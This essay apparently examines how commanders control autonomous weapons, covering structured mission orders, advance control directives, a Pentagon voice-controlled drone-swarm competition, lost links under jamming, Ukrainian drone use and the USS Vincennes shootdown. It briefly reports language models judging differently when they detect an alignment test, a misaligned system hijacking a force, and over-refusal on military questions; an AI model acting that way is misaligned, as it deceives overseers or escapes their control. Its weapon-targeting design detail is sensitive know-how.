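A weapon needs orders that tell it what to do as well as what it must not do. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School have worked on writing such orders since the 1990s, and their experience is a good argument for keeping them simple. Their first robot submarine, Phoenix, had a program that imitated a submarine commander's reasoning in predicate logic, a formal language for statements about things and their properties. It worked well at sea, but the team realised that nobody could, in general, prove such a program correct for a given mission. Its successor, Aries, moved between a finite number of states according to fixed rules, so the team could check every possible outcome and confirm that each mission did what they intended.

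*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a report for the arms company Raytheon, describes the method that grew out of this. Planners divide a mission into goals. Each goal ends in success, failure or an exception, which can mean that the vehicle has broken an ethical constraint or is about to. The order specifies what follows each outcome. Planners write it in a command language that both officers and machines can read. Software then checks the order for gaps and contradictions, and a simulator runs it before the mission.

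A short order of this kind for version B of the radar hunter might look as follows. The munition must never attack within 500 metres of a no-strike entry or within a kilometre of a friendly unit. If it receives an abort order or the two hours end, it moves to goal 5 from wherever it is.

| Goal | Success | Failure | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fly to the box | Go to 2 | Go to 5 | Go to 5 |
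| 2. Find a signal that fits the profile | Go to 3 | Go to 5 | About to leave the box: turn back, resume 2 |
| 3. Check the place against the no-strike list and friendly positions | Go to 4 | Data more than ten minutes old: request an update, go to 2 | Protected place or friendly unit too close: drop this signal, go to 2 |
| 4. Attack | End | Signal lost: climb, go to 2 | New list entry nearby: break off, go to 2 |
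| 5. Fly to the disposal area and disarm | End | Self-destruct over open ground | Self-destruct over open ground |

Five goals with three endings each make fifteen branches, few enough for an officer to go through on paper before signing. The order also handles the field hospital that opened beside the radar at minute fifty. If the new no-strike entry arrives in time, goal 3 ends in an exception and the munition searches elsewhere. The munition could keep cycling between goals 2 and 3. To prevent such endless cycles, Brutzman and colleagues insist that every loop have a condition that ends it, which here is the two-hour limit.

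Distinguishing a failure from an exception is useful in goal 3. The weapon does not attack if it cannot complete its check or if it finds a hospital, but the first case calls for newer data and the second for a different target.

Brutzman and colleagues conclude that qualified robots can correctly follow human orders, which is fair in a narrow sense of "correctly". Their checks can show that an order contains no contradictions or dead ends, but not that the pulses a weapon detects come from an enemy radar.

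In the paper's hardest scenario, an enemy makes a hospital ship appear to give off a warship's signals. In the first variation, an unmanned system detects the apparent threat and immediately sends a swarm of robots to attack the ship, which is a war crime. In the second, the system has to classify the contact and compare it with other evidence, and a person has to confirm the result and authorise lethal force, so no attack takes place. The paper presents this as a success for well-structured orders, but the structure mainly ensured that the decision reached a person. The paper also allows people to authorise force in advance for some missions. Only the system's own comparison of the evidence would then prevent an attack on the hospital ship. The scenario is a design exercise, not a trial at sea, so it doesn't show how often that comparison would succeed.

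An order also has to mean the same thing to every computer that handles it. If one headquarters records a safety margin in metres and an allied one reads the number as feet, a 500-metre margin can shrink to about 150 metres. The C2SIM standards, first published in 2020, address this kind of problem for command systems and simulators. *C2SIM in nutshell*, a guide from the Dutch research organisation TNO, explains that they define what information the systems must exchange but leave open how they send it. An older language in the same family built its orders from who, what, when, where and why, so such formats have had a place for an order's purpose for years. But a munition can receive and store a purpose such as "to protect the air corridor" without using it.

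### Consent recorded beforehand

A commander can write a clear order without thinking it through carefully. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, bases a remedy on the advance care directive, which since the 1970s has let patients set out the treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. Courts and doctors give such a directive more weight if the patient was well informed and discussed it with experts over time. Devitt proposes that commanders similarly prepare an "advance control directive" for any period in which they can't intervene in what an autonomous system does.

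A team of commanders, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts first rehearses the mission in simulation, slowing down systems that act too fast for people to follow and speeding up those that do nothing for days. The team then writes a directive stating which actions the system may take in which circumstances, and which it may not. The commander who signs the directive must know the system thoroughly and accepts responsibility for what it does. More senior commanders need at least a sound summary. During the mission the system keeps a record, which it transmits when communications resume.

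Devitt suggests nine kinds of content:

- a description of the system
- the conditions in which it will operate
- the missions and parameters that the directive authorises
- the legal obligations
- the commander's goals, risk preferences and values
- who is responsible for what, including the manufacturer
- safety procedures
- what to do with a damaged machine
- the records it must keep

The commander's intent fits naturally in the fifth item. For the radar hunter, the commander might write there that the attack is worth making only while aircraft are due to use the corridor.

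The US Navy already does something similar with Aegis, its air-defence system for warships. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) describe how a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the coming mission before each deployment. The board prepares packages of automatic and semi-automatic behaviour that the captain can activate later. This shows that a crew can do the deliberate thinking ashore and leave only a quick choice for the battle, although a ship's crew is still aboard when the package runs.

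Devitt acknowledges plenty of evidence that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter in medicine, because illnesses develop in ways that no conversation covered. Devitt replies that autonomous systems are not people: a force can restrict them to a few well-understood functions, and they won't change their minds about the agreement. Restricting their functions is sensible, but their inability to change their minds is less reassuring in war, where a good subordinate is often one who does. A relative or doctor at the bedside can also read a care directive and work out what the patient would have wanted, while a munition has nobody beside it to interpret its instructions in this way.

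The number of possible situations is also a problem. Suppose ten changes could each happen or not happen during the two-hour search. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a team that spent five minutes on each would need about 85 hours. Most combinations don't matter, but somebody has to decide which ones matter.

Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British troops to disaster. Armies usually draw the lesson that commanders should state the purpose and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. Devitt nonetheless expects directives for machines to be more detailed than orders for people, with many more options and branches. That detail may be unavoidable, but it would make the directives resemble the plan used at Goose Green.

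### Giving orders in plain speech

The Pentagon wants commanders to do less of this writing. On 13 January 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and two partners opened a competition with up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's intent into instructions for a fleet of unmanned vehicles. The commander would express that intent by voice, text or touch (DIU, 2026). Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs one of the partners, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted people to state the desired effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus.

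Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* gives examples of commands from the guidance for companies, including "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left". Another tells the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The first specifies a formation, so a program's mistakes are visible. The second depends on what counts as a threat, which might include a fishing boat if it is moving fast enough.

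A system of this kind converts speech into text, works out what the speaker wants, makes a plan, and translates the plan into commands that each vehicle can execute. Errors in the first and last steps are fairly easy to catch, but in the middle two a language model has to fill gaps in the order. For example, "Keep the corridor safe for our aircraft until dusk" could mean destroying the radar, jamming it, or watching it and warning the pilots. A capable model will choose a plausible interpretation, and the commander may never learn that there were others.

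One remedy is for the software to show the commander a structured order, with its branches and constraints, before any vehicle moves. The commander could then draft the order quickly in ordinary language and still approve a definite version of it. Donovan's statement that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why could support this step, but a commander who has asked for speed may not read a table with fifteen branches.

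The guidance also covers the possibility that enemy jamming will cut the orchestrator off from its user. It requires the display to give a realistic picture of communications and of what the vehicles are doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". Such assumptions are common. For example, a map that still shows five friendly symbols in formation ten minutes after the last message from any of them leads the commander to think the vehicles are still under command.

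In a related Pentagon experiment on 8 January, one drone led three others in a strike on three simulated tanks. The company that supplied the software said a single operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Galliott and Scholz describe a similar division of labour, in which the targets come from outside the software. An order to keep a corridor safe leaves more for the software to decide, because it doesn't specify a target.

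Companies disagreed about how much of this they wanted to do. Anthropic proposed using its model Claude to translate spoken orders and coordinate drones, but not for autonomous targeting or weapons decisions, a limit consistent with its wider dispute with the Pentagon. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition*, the Pentagon chose SpaceX/xAI and two defence companies that had partnered with OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google's submission was also successful, but that the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review. Anthropic's distinction between translating an order and making a weapons decision is clear for an order such as "echelon left", but translating an order that gives only a purpose includes deciding what to attack.

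### When the corridor is no longer needed

Now suppose a storm arrives forty minutes after launch and the air commander cancels the day's flights. The radar is still in the box, with no hospital or friendly unit near it, and it switches on seventy minutes after launch. The rules of engagement still permit the attack. A military radar remains a lawful target, and destroying it would still weaken the enemy. But the commander's intent was to keep the corridor safe until dusk, and nobody will be flying through it.

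If the cancellation never reaches the munition, the way in which people gave it guidance makes no difference. It attacks, unless the order requires regular confirmation that the flights are still on. If the message does arrive, the results differ:

| Form of guidance | What the munition does when it learns that the flights are off |
|---|---|
| Ethical governor | Attacks, unless engineers made a constraint depend on the flights |
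| Commander's weights | Attacks or holds, depending on how far the radar's value falls and how many civilians are nearby |
| Minimal design | Attacks, because a cancelled flight is not a protected object |
| Structured order, as written above | Attacks, because none of its fifteen branches mentions flights |
| Structured order with "flights still planned" as a constraint | Stops searching and goes to the disposal area |
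| Advance control directive | Stops if the team foresaw the cancellation and wrote it in |
| Language model with the intent in plain words | Probably holds or asks, but might decide that the radar will matter tomorrow |

If the radar's value drops from 10 to 2, the left side of the earlier formula falls to 1.8, below the 2.5 on the right, and the munition holds fire. But in an empty field, where *h* is zero, the same weights make it attack any target with a positive value, however small. A commander who wanted to save the munition for later would have to add a penalty to the formula for using it.

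Sometimes nobody would object to destroying an enemy radar after the flights it threatened are cancelled, but the flights may have been cancelled because of a truce that the strike would wreck. The purpose of a strike also affects whether it is proportionate. The staff set the authorised level of collateral damage when the radar threatened that afternoon's aircraft. Once it no longer threatens anyone that day, the military advantage may be smaller, and the same civilian harm could become excessive. A weapon that keeps the old limit might then carry out an unlawful attack while staying within every numerical limit in its order.

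Adding "flights still planned" to the structured order solves this case, but it covers only one way in which the purpose can lapse. Suppose the air commander keeps the flights but reroutes them 200 kilometres to the north. The constraint is still true, so the munition carries on, although the radar no longer threatens anyone. A planner can add a constraint about the route, and then one about the altitude. Each addition turns one piece of intent into a rule, but the purpose can still lapse in a way that nobody wrote a rule for.

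Headquarters may be a better place to do some of this work. If the network records that the radar hunt supports a particular set of flights, any change to those flights could automatically alert the officer in charge of the munition, who would decide whether to abort. The munition would not have to process information about corridors or storms. This requires a working link and an officer with time to look at the alert, but it addresses the most likely cause of the unwanted strike, which is that the people who cancelled the flights didn't know about the munition.

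### Testing models on rules and intent

The table's entry for the language model is the least certain because it is a guess about how the model would behave, while the other entries follow from how the order was written. Researchers have begun to test models on military decisions, mostly on whether they know and follow rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation, the US military's code of official conduct. It measures how accurately models answer and how often they refuse, across different types of military decision. Refusals must be counted separately because a model that declines every question about force breaks no rule but is no help to a staff. The researchers report critical gaps.

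*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) looks at legal risk, moral harm and regional bias in models' military decisions. Regional bias would be a serious fault in an orchestrator, since the same spoken order could lead to different levels of force in different regions. The ASIMOV programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aims to develop benchmarks for both the ethical difficulty of a military situation and an autonomous system's ability to handle it. Without a measure of difficulty, a system could earn a high score on easy cases.

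*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) points to a further difficulty. If a model's judgement changes when a question looks like a test of its values, a good score is weaker evidence of what it would do with an ordinary order in a headquarters.

Following rules is a different skill from dropping a permitted attack because its purpose has lapsed. Testers could measure the second skill by giving a model pairs of scenarios that are identical except that in one the air commander has cancelled the flights that were the reason for attacking a radar, and counting how often the decision changes. The test would also need pairs in which the cancelled flight has nothing to do with the radar. Without them, a model that drops the attack after any cancellation would appear to understand the commander's intent.

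### Is grasping intent what makes a weapon autonomous?

In a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Such a system would use that understanding, and what it perceived around it, to choose its own way to the desired result. The Ministry classed systems without this ability as automated.

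Under this definition, neither version of the radar hunter is autonomous, although both find and attack a target that no person has picked. A weapon with an ethical governor isn't autonomous either, since the governor only checks proposals against rules. The definition therefore excluded nearly every weapon that worries campaigners, much as France's and China's narrow definitions did. But it does reflect how armies judge subordinates, since they value an officer who understands the purpose of an order above one who can only recite it.

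The definition looks rather strange when applied to the corridor. A munition that understood why it was hunting the radar would hold its fire. Yet it would count as autonomous, the kind of machine British ministers said they didn't want, while one that ignored the purpose and attacked would count as automated and therefore acceptable.

The law essay *Programmed to Obey* (2025) looks beyond breaches of particular rules, which are the concern of most objections to autonomous weapons. *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, by Shany and Shereshevsky, concerns a choice that a rule-following machine may lack. The laws of war permit many attacks that they do not require. People sometimes decline to make these attacks, but a weapon whose order contains only permissions and prohibitions has no reason to decline.

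But a weapon that acts on intent can also do more than its rules allow. Suppose the flights are on after all, and the radar drives one kilometre outside the box but still covers the corridor. The intent now supports an attack that the rules forbid. A human pilot would ask for permission. A munition that gave intent priority over rules might follow the radar, perhaps towards the neutral border that was the reason for the limit.

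A force could avoid this by allowing the munition to use the commander's intent to cancel or postpone an attack that the rules permit, but never to justify one that they forbid. This resembles Galliott and Scholz's brake, with the loss of the attack's purpose added to the conditions that stop the weapon. However, it gives the enemy another way to stop the weapon, by faking a cancellation or by tricking its software into classifying the attack as no longer useful. Commanders facing a dangerous radar might well prefer a munition that doesn't take the attack's purpose into account.

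## What happens to control when the weapon loses contact

To fake a cancellation, the enemy has to produce a message that the munition's software will accept. Jamming all messages with radio noise is usually easier. Version B of the radar hunter then operates like version A, which receives nothing after launch.

Loss of contact raises a different problem for each of the three views. Officers who describe the weapon as a subordinate mean that it carries out orders. Once orders stop arriving, that description holds only while the last order still fits the situation. Armed forces are used to subordinates who are out of contact, such as a submarine captain keeping radio silence, but they rely on the captain to notice when an order no longer makes sense. People who want a human to judge each attack can say that a lost link proves their point, though some of them accept missions without a link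 if the limits are tight enough. Critics of the network worry about shared errors and hurried updates, but a weapon that has lost contact receives neither. When the network mistook a repair workshop for the radar and sent B the position, B would have done better if jamming had blocked the message.

### How contact breaks

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that the weapon uses. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a munition is 40 km from its operator's transmitter and 5 km from an equally powerful jammer, it therefore receives the noise at (40/5)² = 64 times the strength of the operator's signal. Directional antennas, relay aircraft and changes of frequency help, but the noise grows stronger relative to the signal as an attacking weapon flies away from its own side's transmitters and towards the enemy's.

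Links also fail without any hostile act. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from a Washington think tank, lists terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth alongside electronic warfare as causes of lost contact. Satellites can relay signals past hills and the horizon, but the force then depends on the satellite service. Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) reported Ukraine's dependence on Starlink, the American satellite internet network. Sometimes a force breaks contact on purpose, because a transmission can reveal the sender's position.

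Jamming often cuts off both a drone's communications and its satellite navigation, but a drone can lose one and keep the other. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry says some of the country's drones find their position by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite pictures.

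If headquarters sends a message only when something changes, half an hour without one may mean that nothing has changed or that the link has failed. Engineers therefore usually have headquarters send a short signal at regular intervals. If the receiver expects a signal every thirty seconds and treats three misses in a row as a lost link, it detects the loss ninety seconds after the last signal, by which time a truck travelling at 40 km/h has moved a kilometre.

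### What a weapon can do without a link

The designers or the staff have to choose beforehand what happens next. There are four basic rules.

| Rule | What it costs the mission | What it leaves of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The attack, though not the weapon, provided it has fuel and can navigate | People can give it fresh orders and launch it again |
| Wait for the link to come back | Fuel and time, and the enemy may shoot it down or move the target | People keep the decision until the fuel runs low, when another rule has to take over |
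| Abort and disarm | The attack and usually the weapon | Nothing is attacked without a person able to intervene, but the disposal area must still be empty |
| Continue on the last order | Nothing at first | Only what people settled before contact ended |

A gliding bomb can't return or wait, so its designers have only the last two rules to choose from.

Suppose a force launches 100 munitions of version B and 60 lose their links. Under the return rule 40 can still attack, while under the continue rule all 100 can. Suppose also that in a hypothetical 3 per cent of the jammed cases something happens that would have led a supervisor to abort, such as a hospital opening. The continue rule then leads, on average, to 60 × 0.03 = 1.8 attacks that should have been stopped, in exchange for up to 60 extra chances to hit a radar. Many commanders would accept that trade, but many campaigners would not.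 The number of jammed munitions also depends on the rule, because the enemy will learn it. If jamming reliably sends munitions home, the enemy has a strong reason to jam all 100.

In 2012 the US Department of Defense required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to make sure that, if communications failed, the weapon would engage only targets that an authorised person had already selected. A drone could therefore finish an attack on a truck that its operator had picked, but couldn't look for another. The requirement would not have covered version B, which selects its own target even when the link works.

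The policy section of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 directive, more generally requires testing and training to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must terminate the engagement or get further input from an operator, and without a link it can only terminate. But the requirement doesn't depend on the link, so a munition that loses contact after ten minutes could keep searching for targets for the rest of its two hours, as long as it stayed within its assigned area. The operator could no longer order it to abort, so the limits on time and area would have to constrain it instead.

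### How fast the last order goes out of date

How well they can do it depends on how quickly things move. If a vehicle travels at speed *v* and nobody has seen it for a time *t*, it can be anywhere within a distance *vt* of its last known position. That is a circle with an area of

π(*vt*)²

At 40 km/h, ten minutes gives a radius of 6.7 km and an area of about 140 square kilometres.

| Time since the last report | Farthest the truck can be | Area it can be in |
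|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1.3 km | 6 square km |
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 square km |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 square km |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 square km |
| 2 hours | 80 km | 20,100 square km |

After about seventeen minutes, the circle is as large as the radar hunter's 400-square-kilometre box. These are upper limits, since trucks mostly keep to roads and a radar crew may have to stop before it can transmit. Still, because the area grows with the square of the time, a report twice as old leaves four times as much ground to search.

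After a weapon loses contact, its information about where a fixed target is stays accurate, but its information about who is there can go out of date within seconds. The coordinates of a bridge are as good after two hours as after two minutes, so continuing on the last order looks much safer than it would against a moving target. But a bus at 40 km/h crosses a 300-metre bridge in 27 seconds, so the people on the bridge may have changed before the weapon has detected that the link is down.

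The same arithmetic shows how much the staff would need to know before launch. Suppose they want to be sure that no vehicle from outside will drive into a square box with sides of length *L* while the weapon is searching. They have to know about every vehicle in the box and within *vt* of its edges, an area of

*L*² + 4*Lvt* + π(*vt*)²

For the original box and two hours, this comes to about 26,900 square kilometres, slightly more than Sicily, and no staff will manage that. Cutting the box to an eighth of its size, 50 square kilometres, while keeping the two hours reduces the figure only to about 22,400. Keeping the original box and cutting the time to an eighth, fifteen minutes, reduces it to about 1,500. Making both cuts reduces it to roughly 650.

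A time limit does far more than an area limit to keep the last order valid. A small area contains fewer things that could go wrong at launch, but outsiders can also reach its center sooner. A treaty or rule of engagement that capped the area but not the duration would limit the less important of the two, at least on land, where there is traffic.

The formula also suggests a compromise between stopping and continuing. If the staff have checked the ground out to 5 km beyond the box, the check is good for 7.5 minutes, the time a vehicle at 40 km/h would take to cover that distance. B could keep searching for that long after the last check that reached it, and then leave. This accounts for vehicles driving in from outside, but not for a ceasefire or for medics who were already in the box and then put up a tent.

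### Bombs that fell back on a preset target

On 15 December 2020 the US Air Force tested two bombs that could share information with each other, in a programme called Golden Horde. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, gives a different account of the test from the one sometimes given, that the weapons lost contact.

An F-16 released small guided bombs over Florida, each with an added radio, processor and seeker that detects satellite navigation jammers. The bombs quickly established communication and detected a jammer. They checked it against rules of engagement that a mission planner had loaded, found that it was not the highest-priority target, and together identified the two targets that were. But the weapon software had been loaded incorrectly, so the part that chose the targets never passed their locations to the part that steered. The bombs flew to a fail-safe location instead.

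The radio link worked, but the connection failed inside each bomb. An officer following only the radio exchange would have heard the bombs select the right targets and had no reason to doubt that they would attack them. A working radio link is therefore weak evidence that a weapon will act on the messages it receives. Version B's supervisor could send an abort order, receive an acknowledgement from B's radio, and still watch B attack. To rule this out, the supervisor would need confirmation from B's steering system that it had changed course.

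The fail-safe worked, but it depended heavily on planning. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the bombs had rejected the jammer as a target and had no directions to any other, so they defaulted to the preset location. Such a place is empty on a test range, but in a war, staff would have to find one within gliding distance that would still be empty when the bombs arrived, and their choice would go out of date like everything else in the order.

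One flight with two bombs can't show how often such faults occur. In later flights, AFRL connected the bombs to the wider command network and had two of them strike one location at the same time, so the fault does not seem to have been fundamental.

### Ukrainian drones under jamming

The war in Ukraine provides much more evidence, though of poorer quality. Michael Carey, who heads an American society for AI governance, describes conditions at the front in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). Ukraine's drone commander says drones make movement close to suicidal within about 25 km of the line on either side. Jamming there routinely cuts the operator's link, so units use terminal guidance, software that steers the drone through the last part of its attack. Human involvement often ends when the drone locks on, some hundreds of metres from the target.

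Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a Russian intercept of one drone's video, in which the drone locks on and continues its mission after losing the signal. A pilot flies an FPV ("first-person view") drone through its camera. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that these short-range drones began getting such guidance on a large scale in 2025, followed in 2026 by fixed-wing drones that range across the supply zone up to about 150 miles (240 km) deep. Ukraine makes millions of the short-range drones a year and tens of thousands of the fixed-wing ones.

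The best recent figure comes from a defence source, who told Janes (2026), a military information company, that Ukrainian forces had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets inside Russia in the three months to early September. The Hornet has a range of more than 200 km, and most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting.

This does not mean that a machine chose the victim in thousands of attacks. A drone that finishes an attack on a truck a pilot picked is *following*, while a drone that finds a truck nobody picked is *choosing*. A drone that only follows isn't an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, and the calculation above gives a favourable result for it. If it flies at 100 km/h and loses its link 500 metres from the truck, it hits eighteen seconds after the pilot last saw the surroundings, and the truck can have moved 200 metres in that time.

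A drone meant only to follow the pilot's target can end up selecting a different one, even if nobody intended it to. Suppose the pilot locks on to the third truck in a convoy, the link fails, and smoke hides the road for five seconds. When the smoke clears, the software may resume tracking whichever object best matches its stored image, which could be the fourth truck or a van that has just turned off the road. A designer could reduce this risk by making the drone give up after losing sight of the target for, say, two seconds, but that would also rule out some good attacks.

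The Hornet seems closer to choosing its own targets. Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026) describes Hornets that autonomously hunt for supply trucks as far as 100 miles behind the front, and Janes' reference work lists autonomous detection as well as tracking and engagement. But "AI guidance and targeting" could also describe a system that proposes a truck to an operator and then follows it, and public accounts don't give the share of strikes in which a person approved the particular vehicle.

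Only one report explicitly describes drones choosing their own targets. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones near Chasiv Yar cut their own communications link in about mid-2024, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without human input. The claim comes from a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. If it is true, the drones lost contact by design rather than through jamming. According to the article, flying without a constant link was already fairly common in Ukraine, but the drones' authority to choose targets was reportedly new.

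Claims about Russia are no easier to pin down. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the weapon itself and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest, but the same paper also calls the V2U fully autonomous. Omand, in the Engelsberg Ideas essay, states that Russia and China have already fielded weapons without a human in the loop. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes a Ukrainian adviser as saying that jamming over Kyiv stops Shaheds (Russia's long-range attack drones) that rely on satellite navigation or radio, but not autonomous ones. "Autonomous" here might mean only that the drone finds its own way to coordinates a person entered. Overall, there is strong evidence that weapons follow targets on their own, but the evidence that they choose them is still thin, though growing.

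### Whether to keep a tether

Soldiers and analysts call the link between weapon and operator a tether, and CSIS describes dependence on it as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. In *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn't ready for it*, the retired US general David Petraeus and his co-author Flanagan predict that the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose. According to Hvylya's summary of the essay, *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype*, commanders would do their work beforehand by setting boundaries, time limits, target criteria and abort conditions, and by planning for communications to fail.

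The reasoning is sound up to a point, because a force that needs a live link for every attack gives the enemy a way to stop its attacks. But it is a prediction, and Ukraine has also found another answer to jamming. Fibre-optic drones trail a thin cable back to the operator, so there is no radio signal to jam. They now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). At least one large force that fights under heavy jamming has therefore mostly kept its operators connected to their drones, by cable instead of radio. The cable's length limits the drone's range, so this does not help a Hornet 150 km behind the front.

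Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, insists that the preference for a human on the loop is practical as well as moral. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American policy group ARI, explains that an enemy can target autonomy itself by corrupting the data behind a weapon or feeding it deceptive signals. Jamming and deception work well together, because an enemy who cuts B's link before switching on a decoy beside a village knows that nobody can warn the munition. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, adds that present systems can't accurately interpret intent, so people must be able to redirect or stop them at every level of command.

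A data link also sends back evidence. Small Wars Journal points out that a weapon with little or no data link may leave no operator log or video, which makes an unlawful attack harder to investigate and easier to deny. An onboard recorder wouldn't help much, since the explosion would normally destroy it.

However, ARI's own view of on-the-loop supervision weakens its case. The group believes such supervision fails in realistic conditions because people trust the machine and have too little time. If so, a working link may preserve only the appearance of control. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* raises the same worry about Ukraine, where operators may face more targets than they can review. Intervening during the attack requires both a link and an operator with the time and attention to use it.

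Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, warns that as machines replace the officers and soldiers who might refuse an order, control of a whole force could come to depend on a single point. One hack, one insider planning a coup or one misaligned system could then redirect a decisive share of the weapons. Torges would borrow protections from nuclear command: authenticated orders, limits on how much of the force any one post can control, and a requirement that more than one party agree to commit it. For B, this might mean that one officer can abort the search but two must approve a new area. Torges expects commanders to resist needing another party's agreement, because it constrains them.

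Carey wants to stop relying on the link for most attacks. Engineers would certify how far each system can be trusted, and commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, each with a limit on autonomy and an expiry time. A munition might attack by itself in an empty cell but need a person's approval in one with a hospital. It would carry the map and a clock from launch, so jamming could not remove the limits. When a cell's time ran out, the weapon would switch to its most restrictive mode until somebody loaded a new designation for the cell.

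This is the most developed substitute for a tether among the 2026 proposals, and it requires someone to sign for each cell. It still depends on navigation, which may drift. Assuming, for illustration, a drift of one kilometre an hour and a tolerance of 500 metres, a munition could rely on its map for half an hour. The proposal depends even more on short expiry times, because "no civilians" describes a cell only as it was when somebody looked. Carey concedes that the main work is keeping the designations correct as the battle moves.

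## Whether supervisors catch the network's errors in air defence

A weapon's orders are hardest to keep correct when the weapon is far away and the enemy is jamming its link. Air defence mostly avoids this problem because the person supervising the missiles usually sits in the same ship or vehicle as the launch controls. The supervisor also has trained colleagues, several displays and superiors on the radio, so people should have as good a chance of catching a network's mistakes in air defence as anywhere else.

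Air-defence crews have also had decades to practise working with networked systems. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a think-tank paper, traces networked air defence back to SAGE, which guarded the United States from the late 1950s. Its computers combined reports from radars around the country's edge and showed operators which defences could reach each aircraft. In the 1980s the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis added modes in which the system selects and attacks targets by itself, because a large raid could overwhelm human operators.

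Official inquiries have examined shootings by Aegis ships in 1988 and 2024 and by a Patriot battery in 2003. In each case, a person decided to fire, and the crew fired on the wrong aircraft.

### How a crew sets and stops the system

An air-defence system gets from a radar echo to a missile launch in roughly five steps:

1. Computers join successive radar echoes into a *track*, a record of one object with a number, position, course, speed and height.
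2. Ships and batteries exchange tracks over a data link, so that everyone should see the same object under the same number.
3. An operator or a program labels the track as friendly, unknown or hostile. Much depends on Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio query that a device on the aircraft answers automatically with a code. Some codes are only for military aircraft, while others are also for airliners.
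4. The computer ranks the threats and works out which weapon can reach each one, and when.
5. A person approves the launch. In automatic mode, the system launches unless somebody stops it.

Crews make the system more or less automatic with rules that they set beforehand. In an invented example, a rule begins "If a track carries the label 'hostile missile', is within 20 km and is coming closer, then...", and the crew completes it with "alert the operator", "recommend a launch" or "launch". The packages of behaviour that Aegis crews prepare before a deployment work in a similar way. The rule's conditions matter as much as its action, because if a friendly jet is mislabelled as a hostile missile, even the most cautious setting shows it to the supervisor as one.

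The supervisor can switch the system back to manual control, which CNAS considers especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. A crew can also leave a weapon in automatic mode but prevent it from firing, as with one of the ship's close-in guns in the 1988 case, which had "hold fire" on. After a launch, a commander can still break off the engagement or order everyone to cease fire.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

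On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry (U.S. Department of Defense, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, 1988) reconstructed the last seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. Times are in Greenwich time and distances in nautical miles.

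| Time | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew thought and did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft leaves Bandar Abbas, 47 miles away, and answers IFF with a code that airliners use | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away, at 6,160 feet and climbing | The identification supervisor sees a military code and reports an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its superior that it will fire at 20 miles. The superior agrees but orders a warning first |
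| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain decides to wait |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports begin that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The ship launches two missiles |

The captain, Will Rogers, had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, estimated that Rogers actually had less than a minute to decide. Meanwhile the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment around the control room.

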